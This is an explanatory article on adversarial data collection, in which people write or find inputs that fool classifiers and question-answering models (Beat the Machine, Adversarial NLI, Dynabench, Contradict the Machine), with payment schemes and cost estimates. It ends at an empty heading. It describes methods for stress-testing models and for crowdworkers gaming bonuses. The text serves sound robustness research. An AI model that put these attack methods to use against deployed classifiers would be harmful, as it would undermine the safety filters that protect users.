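# Asking people to beat a classifier: adversarial data collection with humans and a model in the loop

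## What it means to ask people to beat a classifier

In adversarial data collection, people who can see a machine-learning model's output write examples to try to make it err. Other people then check that each mistake was the model's and not the writer's. Researchers also call this human-and-model-in-the-loop collection. They use the examples to test models and to train new ones.

Most of this work concerns *classifiers*, programs that take an input, such as a web page or a sentence, and assign it one *label* from a fixed list, such as "hate speech" or "benign". Engineers build a classifier by fitting a statistical model to training data, which consists of many inputs that people have already labelled. Most classifiers also output a *confidence score* between 0 and 1 with each label, so one page may be labelled benign at 0.97 and another at 0.55. A "confident" classification is only one with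 a high score. The score comes from the same calculation as the label, so a gap in the training data can produce a wrong label at 0.97 as easily as at 0.55.

People usually judge a classifier by counting how many labelled examples it gets right from a set its builders kept out of training. By that measure progress has been quick. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, point out that GLUE, a set of language tests that its makers had thought beyond the methods of the day, saturated within a year, while models that scored above the human baseline still failed on simple examples. One cause is the *annotation artifact*, a superficial pattern in how people write examples that lets a model guess the label without doing the task. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, cite an early dataset of questions about images in which "2" was the right answer to 39% of the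 questions that began with "how many", so a program could do well on those without using the image. Held-out examples from the same collection share the pattern, so a model can score well on them by guessing the same way. An *out-of-distribution test*, which uses data gathered differently from the training data, may expose the pattern, and so may a person who looks for it.

### One turn, from passage to verdict

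The NLI in Adversarial NLI stands for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Nie and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They gave each worker a passage and a target label, and asked them to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify.

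One worker received a Wikipedia passage on melee weapons and the target label "contradiction", shown in the interface as "definitely incorrect". The passage defines a melee weapon as one used in direct hand-to-hand combat and contrasts it with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled this an entailment. The interface displayed the model's probability for each label, so the worker knew at once that the model was wrong. If the model had been right, the worker would have tried again with the same passage and label, up to ten times in that round. The worker then explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged".

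Two other workers labelled the pair. One chose contradiction and the other chose neutral, so a third worker broke the tie by choosing contradiction. Since two of the three votes matched the target label, the example entered the dataset as a real mistake by the model.

The dissenting vote is defensible, because the passage explains what melee weapons are for but doesn't state that they are useless at a distance. A linguist who later tagged the example listed *exhaustification* among the things the example depends on. This is the habit of reading "used in hand-to-hand combat" as "used only in hand-to-hand combat". Most people read the passage that way, but a strict reader might not. This kind of check shows that enough readers agree, and the organisers decide how many are enough.

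The *writer* composes or finds an example, the *opponent model* is the model the writer tries to fool, and a *validator* is a person who labels the example afterwards. Ideally a validator does not see the writer's label, which might sway the vote. When the opponent model disagrees with the writer, the disagreement is an *apparent error*, since either may be wrong. It becomes a *verified error* when validators confirm the writer's label. Apparent errors can be much more common than verified ones. Across the whole of Adversarial NLI, the opponent models disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of examples, and validators confirmed the model's error on 9.5% of all examples. Both figures are *fooling rates*, the share of submitted examples that the opponent model gets wrong, so a fooling rate is hard to use unless it is clear which kind of error it counts.

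A *round* is one cycle of collecting and checking examples, plus retraining the opponent model if the design calls for it. A *static* opponent stays fixed throughout, while organisers retrain a *dynamic* one after each round, as Nie and colleagues did. *Ordinary collection*, the same writing task with no model to beat, is the natural baseline for any claim that adversarial examples are worth their extra cost.

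### Rare errors and random samples

Arithmetic shows why someone might pay people to hunt for errors instead of checking a random sample. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can keep their ads away from it. Suppose that 0.1% of pages are hateful, and that the classifier misclassifies 5% of hateful pages and 5% of benign ones. A reviewer who inspects 20,000 random pages can expect the following.

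| | Classifier's label: hateful | Classifier's label: benign |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages (20) | 19 | 1 |
| Benign pages (19,980) | 999 | 18,981 |

The error that worries the firm most, a hateful page that passes as benign, turns up once, in the company of about 1,000 false alarms. (The paper's text has a "95% error rate on each class", which must be a slip for 95% accuracy. With a true error rate of 95%, a missed hateful page would turn up about once in every 1,050 pages.)

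If a fraction *p* of pages is hateful and the classifier misses a fraction *m* of those, a reviewer must read about 1/(*pm*) pages to find one miss. A better classifier therefore makes the search longer, and at a miss rate of 1% the reviewer must read 100,000 pages. Reading only the pages that the classifier passed as benign hardly helps, since they make up 18,982 of the 20,000. One missed page also doesn't reveal a pattern. At one miss per 20,000 pages, reviewers would have to read two million pages to collect a hundred misses, and Attenberg and colleagues note that a reliable judgement often takes more than one reader per page.

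A firm that passes a hateful page as benign may never find out, however long it runs the system, whereas a bank that overlooks a fraudulent card payment will eventually hear about it from the customer. The average miss rate can also hide failures on rare kinds of hate. Hatred of dwarves or of data miners, both real cases according to Attenberg and colleagues, is much rarer online than racial hatred. A classifier could miss every page of one such kind and still keep its 5% miss rate, as long as that kind made up no more than 5% of all hateful pages.

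### Uncertain cases and confident mistakes

A more efficient plan is to have the reviewers check the cases with the lowest confidence scores. This is the core of much *active learning*, a family of methods for choosing which unlabelled cases people should label next. Although limited, the plan is sensible because errors are common where two labels have nearly equal scores, and labelling those cases helps the builders fix the boundary between the classes.

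But the low score had already marked those cases as doubtful. Attenberg and colleagues call them known unknowns. An *unknown unknown* is a case where the model is confident and wrong, so a procedure that reviews the most uncertain cases first reaches it last. Reviewers may well find more errors per hour with active learning than with random sampling, but fewer unknown unknowns.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a pet classifier trained on images of black dogs, and white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the model may rely on it and not use whiskers or nose shape. It would then classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Active learning would request labels for animals of in-between colours, not for the white dog. A person who knows that dogs can be white, and suspects that the training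 images lacked white dogs, might find the fault on the first try. Attenberg and colleagues paid people larger bonuses for finding mistakes that the model made with more confidence.

A program can also search for confident mistakes. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose one that sorts the model's confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar scores. It requests a human label for one case from each group, then concentrates its remaining requests on groups where labels have revealed errors, while giving some extra weight to groups it has barely sampled. The researchers say the mistakes must cluster and the recorded features must distinguish the clusters; otherwise the program does no better than blind search. The program also searches only the existing pool of cases, so it cannot find a white dog if the pool contains none, whereas a writer can go and find a photograph of one.

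A person's search for errors cannot show how often a classifier fails. If a quarter of the submitted pages fool the classifier, it does not necessarily err on a quarter of the web, because writers chose those pages as likely to fool it. An organisation that wants to know how often its system fails still needs a random sample, with the expense that the table implies.

### Filtering and automated attacks

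The word "adversarial" also covers other methods that build hard datasets from a model's failures. In *adversarial filtering*, researchers run models over a stock of candidate examples and keep the ones that are hard for the models. Nie and colleagues count AFLite, a 2020 method for removing spurious patterns from datasets, as an example. Nobody writes new examples in response to the model, so the filtered dataset can be no more varied than the stock. Filtering also tends to collect mislabelled examples, because a model that classifies one correctly is counted as wrong. Apparent model errors in adversarial collection have the same problem, and in both cases the remedy is for people to check the labels. The sentiment-analysis project on Dynabench, a platform described below, used both methods. Workers wrote sentences to fool a model, while the team gathered hard examples from existing text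 and validated them.

*Automated red-teaming* replaces the human writer with a program or another model. Early examples listed by Kiela and colleagues include adding a sentence to a passage to mislead a question-answering system and altering a single character to change a text classifier's output. Many such attacks make a small change to an existing example that should not affect the correct answer, so the attacker can reuse the old label. A person who writes a new example has no old label to reuse, which is one reason the human method needs validators.

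### From Beat the Machine to Dynabench

In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues had workers look for misclassified web pages. In 2017, Ettinger and colleagues adapted Build It Break It, a contest format from computer security, so that some teams built language systems and others tried to break them. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues published attacks on a filter for offensive dialogue, Wallace and colleagues published trivia questions written to defeat question-answering systems, and Adversarial NLI appeared. In 2020, Bartolo and colleagues published Beat the AI, on reading comprehension, and Vidgen and colleagues reported the first results of a hate-speech collection that continued into 2021. Facebook's AI laboratory opened Dynabench in September 2020 as a shared platform for such projects. Public contests against chat models have since extended the method to systems that write text instead of choosing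 a label. Kiela and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty of judging such systems, since without a fixed list of labels somebody must first decide what counts as a wrong answer.

Dynabench runs in a web browser. A visitor picks a task, writes an example, and immediately sees the opponent model's probabilities. An "inspect model" view shows how much each word contributed to the result. The visitor can explain why the model might have failed, and other people check the examples that fooled it. Project owners can also recruit paid workers through Mechanical Turk. Kiela and colleagues chose the adversarial form because they wanted to measure worst-case performance, which they thought was more informative than average performance for systems that might be put to critical use. They hypothesized that the field would progress faster if it collected data and tested models this way. They reported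 these figures for the first four tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Fooling rate (verified errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues define the rate as validated errors divided by all examples, and warn that it may not be comparable across tasks with different interfaces and opponent models. The 33.2% in the first row calls for more caution, because it must be based on some other count. The first three rounds in that row are Adversarial NLI, which has about 169,000 examples and a verified fooling rate of 9.5%. That leaves about 1,000 examples for the fourth round. Even if all of them fooled the model, the rate over all four rounds would be about 10%.

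In 2021 Dynabench opened to outside researchers, who could apply to create a new task and then run it from a dashboard (Facebook AI, 2021). MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its MLPerf speed tests of AI hardware, later took over the platform, and Facebook Research's *Dynabench* code repository now directs contributors to MLCommons. When MLCommons announced a working group for the platform, it reported more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. The same announcement puts the launch in 2018, but the launch post, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), is dated September 24, 2020. MLCommons has since merged the working group with DataPerf, a project on measuring the quality of datasets.

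It is harder to establish whether people still collect much data on Dynabench. In January 2026, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still listed it as the platform behind the merged group's work, and still gave the founders' hypothesis about faster progress as the group's key scientific question. The page's aims include three new tasks a year and a major task on safety, but MLCommons had published the same list in July 2025, so it is weak evidence of recent activity. In July 2026, Meta AI's *DynaBench* page still invited visitors to create and validate examples. The design remains influential. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other embodied systems, treats Dynabench as the clearest precedent for benchmarks that renew themselves from the failures of the systems they test. Anyone planning to collect data on the platform would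 need to confirm that it is accepting new tasks.

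## Setting the task and the payments

On any platform, organisers must tell writers what to look for and what they will earn for finding it. Beat the Machine is a useful example because Attenberg and colleagues describe the versions of their game that failed as well as the one they kept.

The game grew out of problems with an earlier way of collecting training data. In a related talk, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) explains that advertisers often wanted a new page classifier within days, for example to keep a drug company's ads off pages about swine flu. To get training data quickly, he and his colleagues paid workers to search the web for pages of a given kind. But the workers had no reason to look for anything new, so eventually their submissions resembled earlier ones and the classifier stopped improving. It still did very well in tests because the test pages came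 from the same submissions, but it failed with high confidence on pages unlike any that workers had sent in.

### Four versions of one game

In the first version of Beat the Machine, players on Mechanical Turk submitted the addresses of web pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page where the classifier's label differed from the one given by trusted judges. To prevent some kinds of gaming, the researchers recruited the judges outside Mechanical Turk. The live system used people they had trained and hired through oDesk, a freelancing site, and the experiments used student interns.

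The judges took between a few minutes and a few hours to reach each page, so players could not tell whether one idea had worked before they tried the next. This gave them little chance to improve.

The researchers then had the system classify each address immediately. A player might see that the system had classified a page as containing hate speech, and had to say whether that was correct. Players who disagreed could submit the page and receive provisional points right away, which turned into cash once the judges confirmed the mistake.

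With instant feedback, players soon found that the easiest way to earn points was to submit false alarms, which were plentiful. The researchers mainly wanted hate speech that the classifier had missed. Other players cheated by submitting random web addresses and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong, hoping a judge would agree.

The third version split the game into two tasks, one for finding offensive pages that the classifier labelled benign and one for finding benign pages that it labelled offensive. Players found this easier to understand. The system could also reject some submissions without a judge. In the first task, it could reject pages that the classifier clearly labelled hateful, so players could no longer submit them and claim they were harmless.

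A flat bonus still paid as much for a narrow mistake as for a confident one. So in the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, up to 1,000 points (50 cents) at close to 100%. A mistake at 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Players also received a small bonus when the classifier labelled a page correctly but with little confidence, such as when it scored a hateful page as 60% likely to be hateful.

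### What the players found, and what it cost

Attenberg and colleagues ran the final version against two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with *stratified sampling*, which they describe as the standard check. A program divides the classifier's confidence scores into bands of equal width and draws the same number of random pages from each band for people to inspect. Pages the classifier is unsure about make up a larger share of this sample than of the web as a whole, so inspectors find more errors than in a plain random sample. The comparison measures verified errors as a share of the pages that people inspected.

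| Classifier | Stratified sampling | Beat the Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The comparison is somewhat biased in the game's favor, because players saw the classifier's label before they submitted a page and could drop any page that it got right. Those discarded tries don't appear in the 27%, so the figure measures how productively the judges spent their time and is a poor guide to how often a player's idea worked. It is also odd that 73% of the hate-speech submissions failed even though players knew the classifier's label. Some were probably attempts to cheat, some honest disagreements with the judges, and some pages that the classifier labeled correctly but with uncertainty, submitted for the small bonus. Attenberg and colleagues don't break these failures down, and their text gives percentages without the number of pages or players.

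The severity of the errors is better evidence for the game. A quarter of the errors players found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled benign with 100% confidence. Most of the errors from stratified sampling were near misses. Drawing more pages from the low-confidence bands would have raised the 9% and 16%, but only by adding near misses.

At a 27% success rate, a player's expected bonus would be 13.5 cents per submission if every win earned 50 cents. The true figure must have been lower, because only a quarter of the errors were at full confidence. If the rest had earned 30 cents on average, the expected bonus would have been about 9.5 cents. These figures leave out the small bonuses for uncertain pages, whose size the researchers don't give. The base fee was only a fifth of a cent per address, so nearly all of a player's pay depended on winning. At five minutes a page, a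 player would have made at most about $1.64 an hour from the base fee and error bonuses.

When the organisers' costs are counted in money instead of pages inspected, the game is not clearly a cheaper way than stratified sampling to find errors in the adult-content or hate-speech classifier. Ipeirotis said in his talk that an undergraduate intern classified 200 adult websites an hour for $15, or 7.5 cents a site. At that price, finding an error in the adult-content classifier would cost about 47 cents by stratified sampling and up to 81 cents through the game, since the organisers pay the bonus as well as the judge. Finding a hate-speech error would cost about 83 cents by sampling and at most 79 cents through the game.

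It was much cheaper for the errors that the firm cared about most. If a quarter of the hate-speech errors were misses at full confidence, each of those cost at most about $3.14. Finding one missed hateful page among 20,000 random ones would cost $1,500 in intern time. These figures are rough, because they use a price from a different labelling job and leave out the small bonuses and the platform's fees, but even large corrections would not close the gap.

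### A test for coherent blind spots

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the errors that players had found had something in common, since unrelated errors would give the classifier's builders little idea of what to fix. They trained a new model to separate the offensive pages that the original classifier had passed as benign from the benign pages that it had labelled offensive. They used *cross-validation*, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, changing which part is held back each time. The new model did well, and better than a model trained in the same way on pages from the stratified sample.

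Attenberg and colleagues then tested each model on the other's pages, and both did poorly. They concluded that the players had found whole regions of classifier failures that stratified sampling had missed.

Part of the coherence may have come from the players. Ipeirotis observed that once people find a hole, such as multilingual pornography, they keep probing it. If one player submits thirty pornographic pages in the same language, some will end up in the training set and some in the test set, and the new model will do well on the test pages. The hole is real, but the test makes the pages players found look more orderly than the classifier's failures are in general. Holding out all of a player's pages together would be a stricter test.

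Attenberg and colleagues don't discuss another difficulty. Every page in the players' set was an error by the original classifier, so the right label was always the opposite of the one it gave. A new model could do well just by learning the original's rule in reverse. This would be easiest with confident errors, which lie far from the boundary between the classes, and the players' set had many of those. The poor results on the other set of errors count somewhat against this explanation, because a reversed rule should work on any of the original classifier's mistakes, though less reliably on those near the boundary.

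Even a coherent blind spot may be rare on the web, and the test does not estimate how common such pages are. Ipeirotis planned to find out by searching for pages similar to the errors. A coherent blind spot may also be hard to fix. He reported that the team could not add the errors to the existing classifier without making it perform worse.

### Paying for new holes

The final design of the 2011 paper pays as much for the hundredth page from a known hole as for the first. In his talk, Ipeirotis described a scheme in which players would earn the most for a confident error that the organisers could not have predicted, a medium amount for a confident error of a kind they already expected, and little for a page on which the classifier was uncertain. The organisers would need a way to recognise known holes, and a model trained on earlier finds, like the one in the coherence test, could do this.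 Ipeirotis also wanted to raise the reward for errors that turned out to be common on the web, which would discourage players from looking for rare cases.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost published a journal version of the work in 2015. Provost (2017), in the lecture slides *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, reports that this version paid $1 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent "if the machine already knows". The top payment is twice that of 2011. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, describe the 2015 game as paying in proportion to the size of the failure, so Provost's two amounts may be the ends of a scale rather than flat rates. Either way, players would have almost no reason to submit a page that the classifier handles well.

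Organisers can also steer a search by choosing who does it. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science about the journal paper, Ipeirotis described a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. Its training data already covered past cases, so the team asked independent financial analysts to come up with kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet, a task ordinary web users could hardly do, whatever the bonus.

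### Giving players a rule to break

Players of Beat the Machine had the whole web to search and no hint about where to begin. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) supplied hints in the form of rules. Its program examines cases that a classifier confidently gives a chosen label, such as "positive" for a film review, and derives short rules that roughly predict when the classifier will do so. One rule might be that the classifier will confidently call a review positive if it contains "best" but not "bad".

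A worker sees the rule and a real review that fits it. If the review is negative, the worker reports it as an unknown unknown. If it is positive, the worker has to rewrite it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule, for example "The best part was the walk home." A worker who cannot do this may reject the task.

Vandenhof and Law score each request to a worker as 1 if it produces a confident error and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract a fixed cost for the task the worker did. Their program tries to maximize the total. It mostly presents rules that have already produced errors, much as the program of Lakkaraju and colleagues does with groups of cases.

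They ran the method on Mechanical Turk with film reviews, Amazon food reviews, and text messages that might be spam. Workers tried to beat a simple classifier that uses the words in a text but not their order. The total score was higher than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues' search program by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages. Workers' rewrites and errors already present in the data both contributed substantially.

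When the researchers ran the method without showing workers any rule, results were much worse on food reviews and text messages, but not on film reviews. The film rules described the classifier poorly. Their precision was only 60.7%, so many texts that fitted a rule would not have received a confident "positive" anyway. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as choosing them by past success. An organiser who wants to copy the method could therefore choose rules at random, which avoids its most complicated component, and would do better to put the effort into getting accurate rules.

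Three features of the experiment make the gains hard to carry over to other projects. The score depends on the cost assigned to each action, and the short paper doesn't list the costs. Vandenhof and Law also created the blind spots themselves by removing a cluster of similar texts from the training data, and natural blind spots may be harder to describe in a rule. Finally, they assume that the worker knows the right label, so a careless rewrite that was still positive could be counted as a classifier error.

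Liu and colleagues reversed the order of Beat the Machine in a 2020 variant. As Han and colleagues describe it, people look for patterns among confident errors, and the organisers use those patterns to train a second classifier that finds more errors of the same kind. One good observation can then yield many examples, but only if people can put the pattern into words.

### Images, and games between people

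Workers can rewrite a film review more easily than they can produce a photograph to order. Han and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to ask workers to create images that a classifier gets wrong, and that even searching the web for them is hard to do at scale. They instead used descriptions of images that people had written for another purpose. Their program compares how similar images are according to the descriptions with how similar they are according to the classifier. When the two differ for an image that the classifier labels confidently, the program flags the label as a likely mistake. In one example, a classifier trained only on zebras, birds and trains labelled an airplane "bird" with 0.999 confidence. Nobody sees the classifier's output or tries to beat it, so there is no bonus to game, but the method also misses whatever examples a person determined to fool the classifier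 might have thought of.

CATS4ML, an image contest that Google presented in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), still had people do the searching, but only within a fixed collection. According to Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021), Google invited researchers, software developers and enthusiasts to pick images from its Open Images Dataset. The contest had 24 target labels, and entrants looked for real-world pictures that a model would confidently get wrong. A fixed collection prevents entrants from staging or doctoring pictures and lets the organisers spot duplicate submissions immediately. But, as with search programs, entrants can find only what the collection contains.

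Some games get players to check one another. In Fool Me Twice, which Eisenschlos and colleagues published in 2021, a player writes claims based on evidence from Wikipedia. Another player sees two claims, one of them false, and tries to identify the false one before time runs out, giving up points to see more of the evidence. The writer's opponent is a person rather than a model, so the game is closely related to adversarial data collection but not an instance of it. It discourages annotation artifacts, because a rival who notices that a writer's false claims all sound alike will start to win. However, a claim that fools a hurried person may not fool a model, and vice versa.

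CommonsenseQA 2.0, by Talmor and colleagues, also from 2021, keeps a model as the opponent. Players write yes-or-no questions to mislead it and help check other players' questions. They earn extra points for using phrases that the game supplies, which gives the designers some control over the subject matter. The phrases address the same weakness as Ipeirotis's higher reward for unexpected errors, but they steer players toward new material before writing begins instead of rewarding novelty afterwards.

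### Choices for the designer, and the gaming they invite

The first version of Beat the Machine showed that instant feedback is hard to do without, but it also helps cheats. The provisional points revealed roughly how confident the classifier was. A cheat could look for pages that the classifier labelled correctly with full confidence and claim that the labels were wrong. If a judge mistakenly accepted such a claim, the cheat would earn the full 50 cents. If judges accepted 2% of these claims, the cheat would average 1 cent a submission, five times the base fee, for a few seconds' work. Organisers can lower that return by suspending players whose claims the judges nearly always reject.

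Separate tasks for the two directions of error don't remove this opportunity. In the example of the firm with 20,000 pages, the classifier labels 18,982 of them benign, so about 95% of random pages would pass the automatic check in the task for missed hate speech. But separate tasks let organisers set a price for each direction. Equal prices make sense only if the two kinds of error are equally useful and equally hard to find. They were not for AdSafe Media, the advertising firm that supplied data for the project. A high price for missed hate speech will also attract borderline pages, such as a news report that quotes a slur, so players need a definition that settles those cases before they start.

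The number of tries changes both the data and the fooling rate. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of fooling the model, a writer with ten tries at the same passage will succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The organisers could truthfully report either figure, so readers need to know whether the rate is per attempt or per passage. With many tries and instant feedback, a writer can keep changing one word at a time until the model's label changes, which takes little thought and tends to produce near misses. With only one or two tries, writers have more reason to reuse a trick that worked before.

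A bonus that grows with the model's confidence has to grow steeply enough to make confident mistakes, the "unknown unknowns", worth finding. Attenberg and colleagues say that their bonus was proportional to confidence but don't give the formula, which could take at least two forms. If the bonus is 50 cents times the confidence, a mistake at 60% earns 30 cents and one at 100% earns 50. A player who can find three mistakes at 60% in the time it takes to find one at 100% will earn 90 cents from them, and so has good reason to ignore the unknown unknowns. If the bonus instead starts from zero at 50% confidence and rises to 50 cents at 100%, the three mistakes at 60% earn only 30 cents in total, and the confident mistake pays better. Organisers can time a few players in a trial to see which errors their own formula favours.

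The judges' pay needs the same care, because a judge can also earn money without doing the work. Ipeirotis gives the example of a set of websites, 85% of them suitable for a general audience and 15% pornographic. A judge who marks every site as suitable without looking is wrong 15% of the time. A conscientious judge who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time, so looks worse to an organiser who pays by overall accuracy. Marking everything as benign would work the same way in the task for missed hate speech if most submissions were benign, and it would deny honest players their bonuses.

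Ipeirotis also advises against a fixed quality threshold for payment. Good workers then have no reason to do better than the threshold, and organisers lose people whose work is somewhat worse but still useful. He prefers to scale pay with quality. In another labelling project he tried covertly punishing bad answers with artificial delays and images that failed to load, and rewarding good ones with variety and quick results. Workers who had been submitting junk soon left, though 15% of them began to do good work, and bots carried on unaffected. The slides don't give the number of workers. An organiser who copied the idea would probably also delay some honest workers by misjudging their answers, and those workers would have no way to find out why or to appeal.

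## Recruiting, equipping and protecting the writers

A bonus motivates writers to look for examples that fool the model, but what they find also depends on their knowledge and on how much of the model they can see. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited people who already wrote difficult questions as a hobby and gave them an unusually full view of the model.

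### Quiz writers who could see the model's clues

The writers came from Quizbowl, an academic quiz in which a moderator reads a paragraph-long question and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The clues run from obscure to easy, so the better player usually answers first. Wallace and colleagues offered prizes for questions they used in live matches between people and computers.

The interface updated as the writer typed. One panel listed the model's top five guesses and, if the top guess was right, marked the point in the question where the model first answered correctly. Another panel highlighted the words that contributed most to the guess. The two opposing models were a text-search system and a neural network.

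One writer chose Johannes Brahms as the answer and began with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown the composer some pieces. The model got the answer within a few words. The writer saw that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The model then guessed Chopin. Later in the question, the model identified Brahms from the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", so the writer put the title in German, which fooled the model.

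The 115 participants wrote 1,213 questions. They didn't have to stump the model, and could submit a question as it stood if they gave up. On the first batch, written against the search system, a neural model that the writers hadn't targeted answered 32.4% correctly, compared with 54.1% of ordinary questions. Questions written against the neural network were less useful, because the search system handled most of them as well as before.

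People did not find the new questions harder. Wallace and colleagues had experienced players answer 60 of them, mixed with 60 from a national high-school championship. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the others, a gap that chance could explain, and they answered the new ones earlier. The best Quizbowl system beat a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions in 2017, but later lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on 40 of the new ones.

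It is less clear how much the highlighting helped. No group attacked the models without it, so the study can't separate its effect from the writers' skill. The edit logs show that the search system changed its answer from "conic section" to "sphere" after a writer deleted the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola". They also show that a writer followed the highlights against the neural network, failed at every step and gave up. In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing stock clues they had thought were original.

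### Assistants that suggest a question

Most crowd workers have never written quiz questions and may need help to get started. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) gave workers on Mechanical Turk a second model that drafted questions. The workers read a Wikipedia passage, highlighted an answer in it and wrote a matching question. They could ask the second model for a draft, then accept it, edit it, ignore it or ask for another.

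The researchers randomly assigned workers to 20 experimental arms. Two arms had no assistant, one using ordinary collection and the other adversarial collection. Three arms added an assistant to ordinary collection, and nine added one to adversarial collection. The remaining six arms were also adversarial, but the assistant suggested both the question and the answer.

Some assistants were trained on SQuAD (a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages), some on AdversarialQA (questions that people had written to fool earlier models), and some on both. Some first offered the drafts they rated most probable, some those that the opponent answered worst, and some those that the opponent answered with least confidence.

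Bartolo and colleagues collected 2,000 validated examples in each arm and trained the same kind of question-answering model on each set. The two scores in the table below measure how closely each model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, out of 100. The "hard test" contains questions that people wrote to fool BERT, an older language model. The "outside test" is MRQA, a group of out-of-distribution question-answering datasets.

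| Arm | Median time per example | Fooling rate (verified errors) | Time per verified error | Hard test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no assistant | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 192 min | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 81 min | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, least-confident drafts | 62.1 s | 2.41% | 55 min | 31.1 | 58.4 |
| Adversarial, probable drafts, answers suggested | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 16 min | 40.3 | 55.9 |
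| Adversarial, worst-answered drafts, answers suggested | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 11 min | 36.2 | 55.2 |

(The assistant in the third row learned from SQuAD, and those in the last two rows from AdversarialQA.)

The paper's abstract reports a speed-up of over 30% and a fivefold rise in the fooling rate, but these come from different arms. The fastest adversarial arm cut the time per example by 37% and tripled the fooling rate. The arm with the highest fooling rate, 9.53%, was only 8% faster than adversarial collection without an assistant. The arm in the last row of the table was 28% faster and had five times the fooling rate, which is the closest any arm came to both gains.

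The trained models improved much less consistently. Models trained on assisted data scored up to 6.1 points higher on the hard test than those trained on plain adversarial data, but none scored higher on the outside test. Bartolo and colleagues found that an assistant tended to help most on tests that resembled its own training data. An assistant would therefore help an organiser a lot in collecting a list of failures, but might not help at all in collecting broadly useful training data.

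At a fooling rate of 1.86%, only about 37 of the 2,000 examples in the plain adversarial arm fooled the model. That arm still beat ordinary collection by 6.8 points on the outside test, so most of the benefit probably came from questions that workers wrote to fool the model but that it answered correctly.

### What an error costs from different writers

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their own experience of writing adversarial questions. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 100 questions on Dynabench for a shared task, a contest in which several teams work on one problem.

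Dynabench recorded 45 successes, which outside validators had not yet checked. In ten more cases, the annotators thought the model was wrong but the platform had accepted its answer. The platform counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the annotator's answer scored above 40%, so "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" passed when the correct answer was "a sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The annotators noticed that the model preferred short answers and began asking for details such as the "full location" of a story. They concede that many of their successful questions were unnatural.

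An annotator working alone spent about 26 minutes on each success. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three needed 74. A pair took only 23 minutes by the clock, which supports the annotators' description of pairs as "almost as efficient" as one person, but an employer would pay for both people's time. The annotators found the work less tedious in pairs and thought this might prevent burnout.

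The linguists and crowd workers can be roughly compared because both groups faced question-answering models from the same line of research. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people $15 an hour to take surveys. At that rate, an unassisted crowd worker's 81 minutes per error would cost about $20, and an error found with the best assistant would cost less than $3. Some contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers earn over $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. At $50 an hour, a linguist's 26 minutes per error would cost about $21.

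Several things could change these figures. The linguists could skip passages that looked hopeless, and validators might have rejected some of their successes. The crowd workers earned a bonus for fooling the model but did not have to fool it. The figures also exclude the cost of validators. Even so, they give no reason to expect experts to be cheaper on passages of general interest.

The stronger reason to hire experts is that they find different errors. In a sample of 100 Quizbowl questions, Wallace and colleagues judged that 26% used clues new to the models. One question about Lillian Hellman's play *The Little Foxes* cited a critic who had praised it for getting the price of a dozen eggs right. The linguists succeeded on all 4 of their questions about science but 8 of 23 about sport. They knew more about science, though the sports passages contained more lists of facts, which they found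 hard to use. The linguists recommend experts for technical subjects and crowd workers for general knowledge.

### Screening, practice and continuing review

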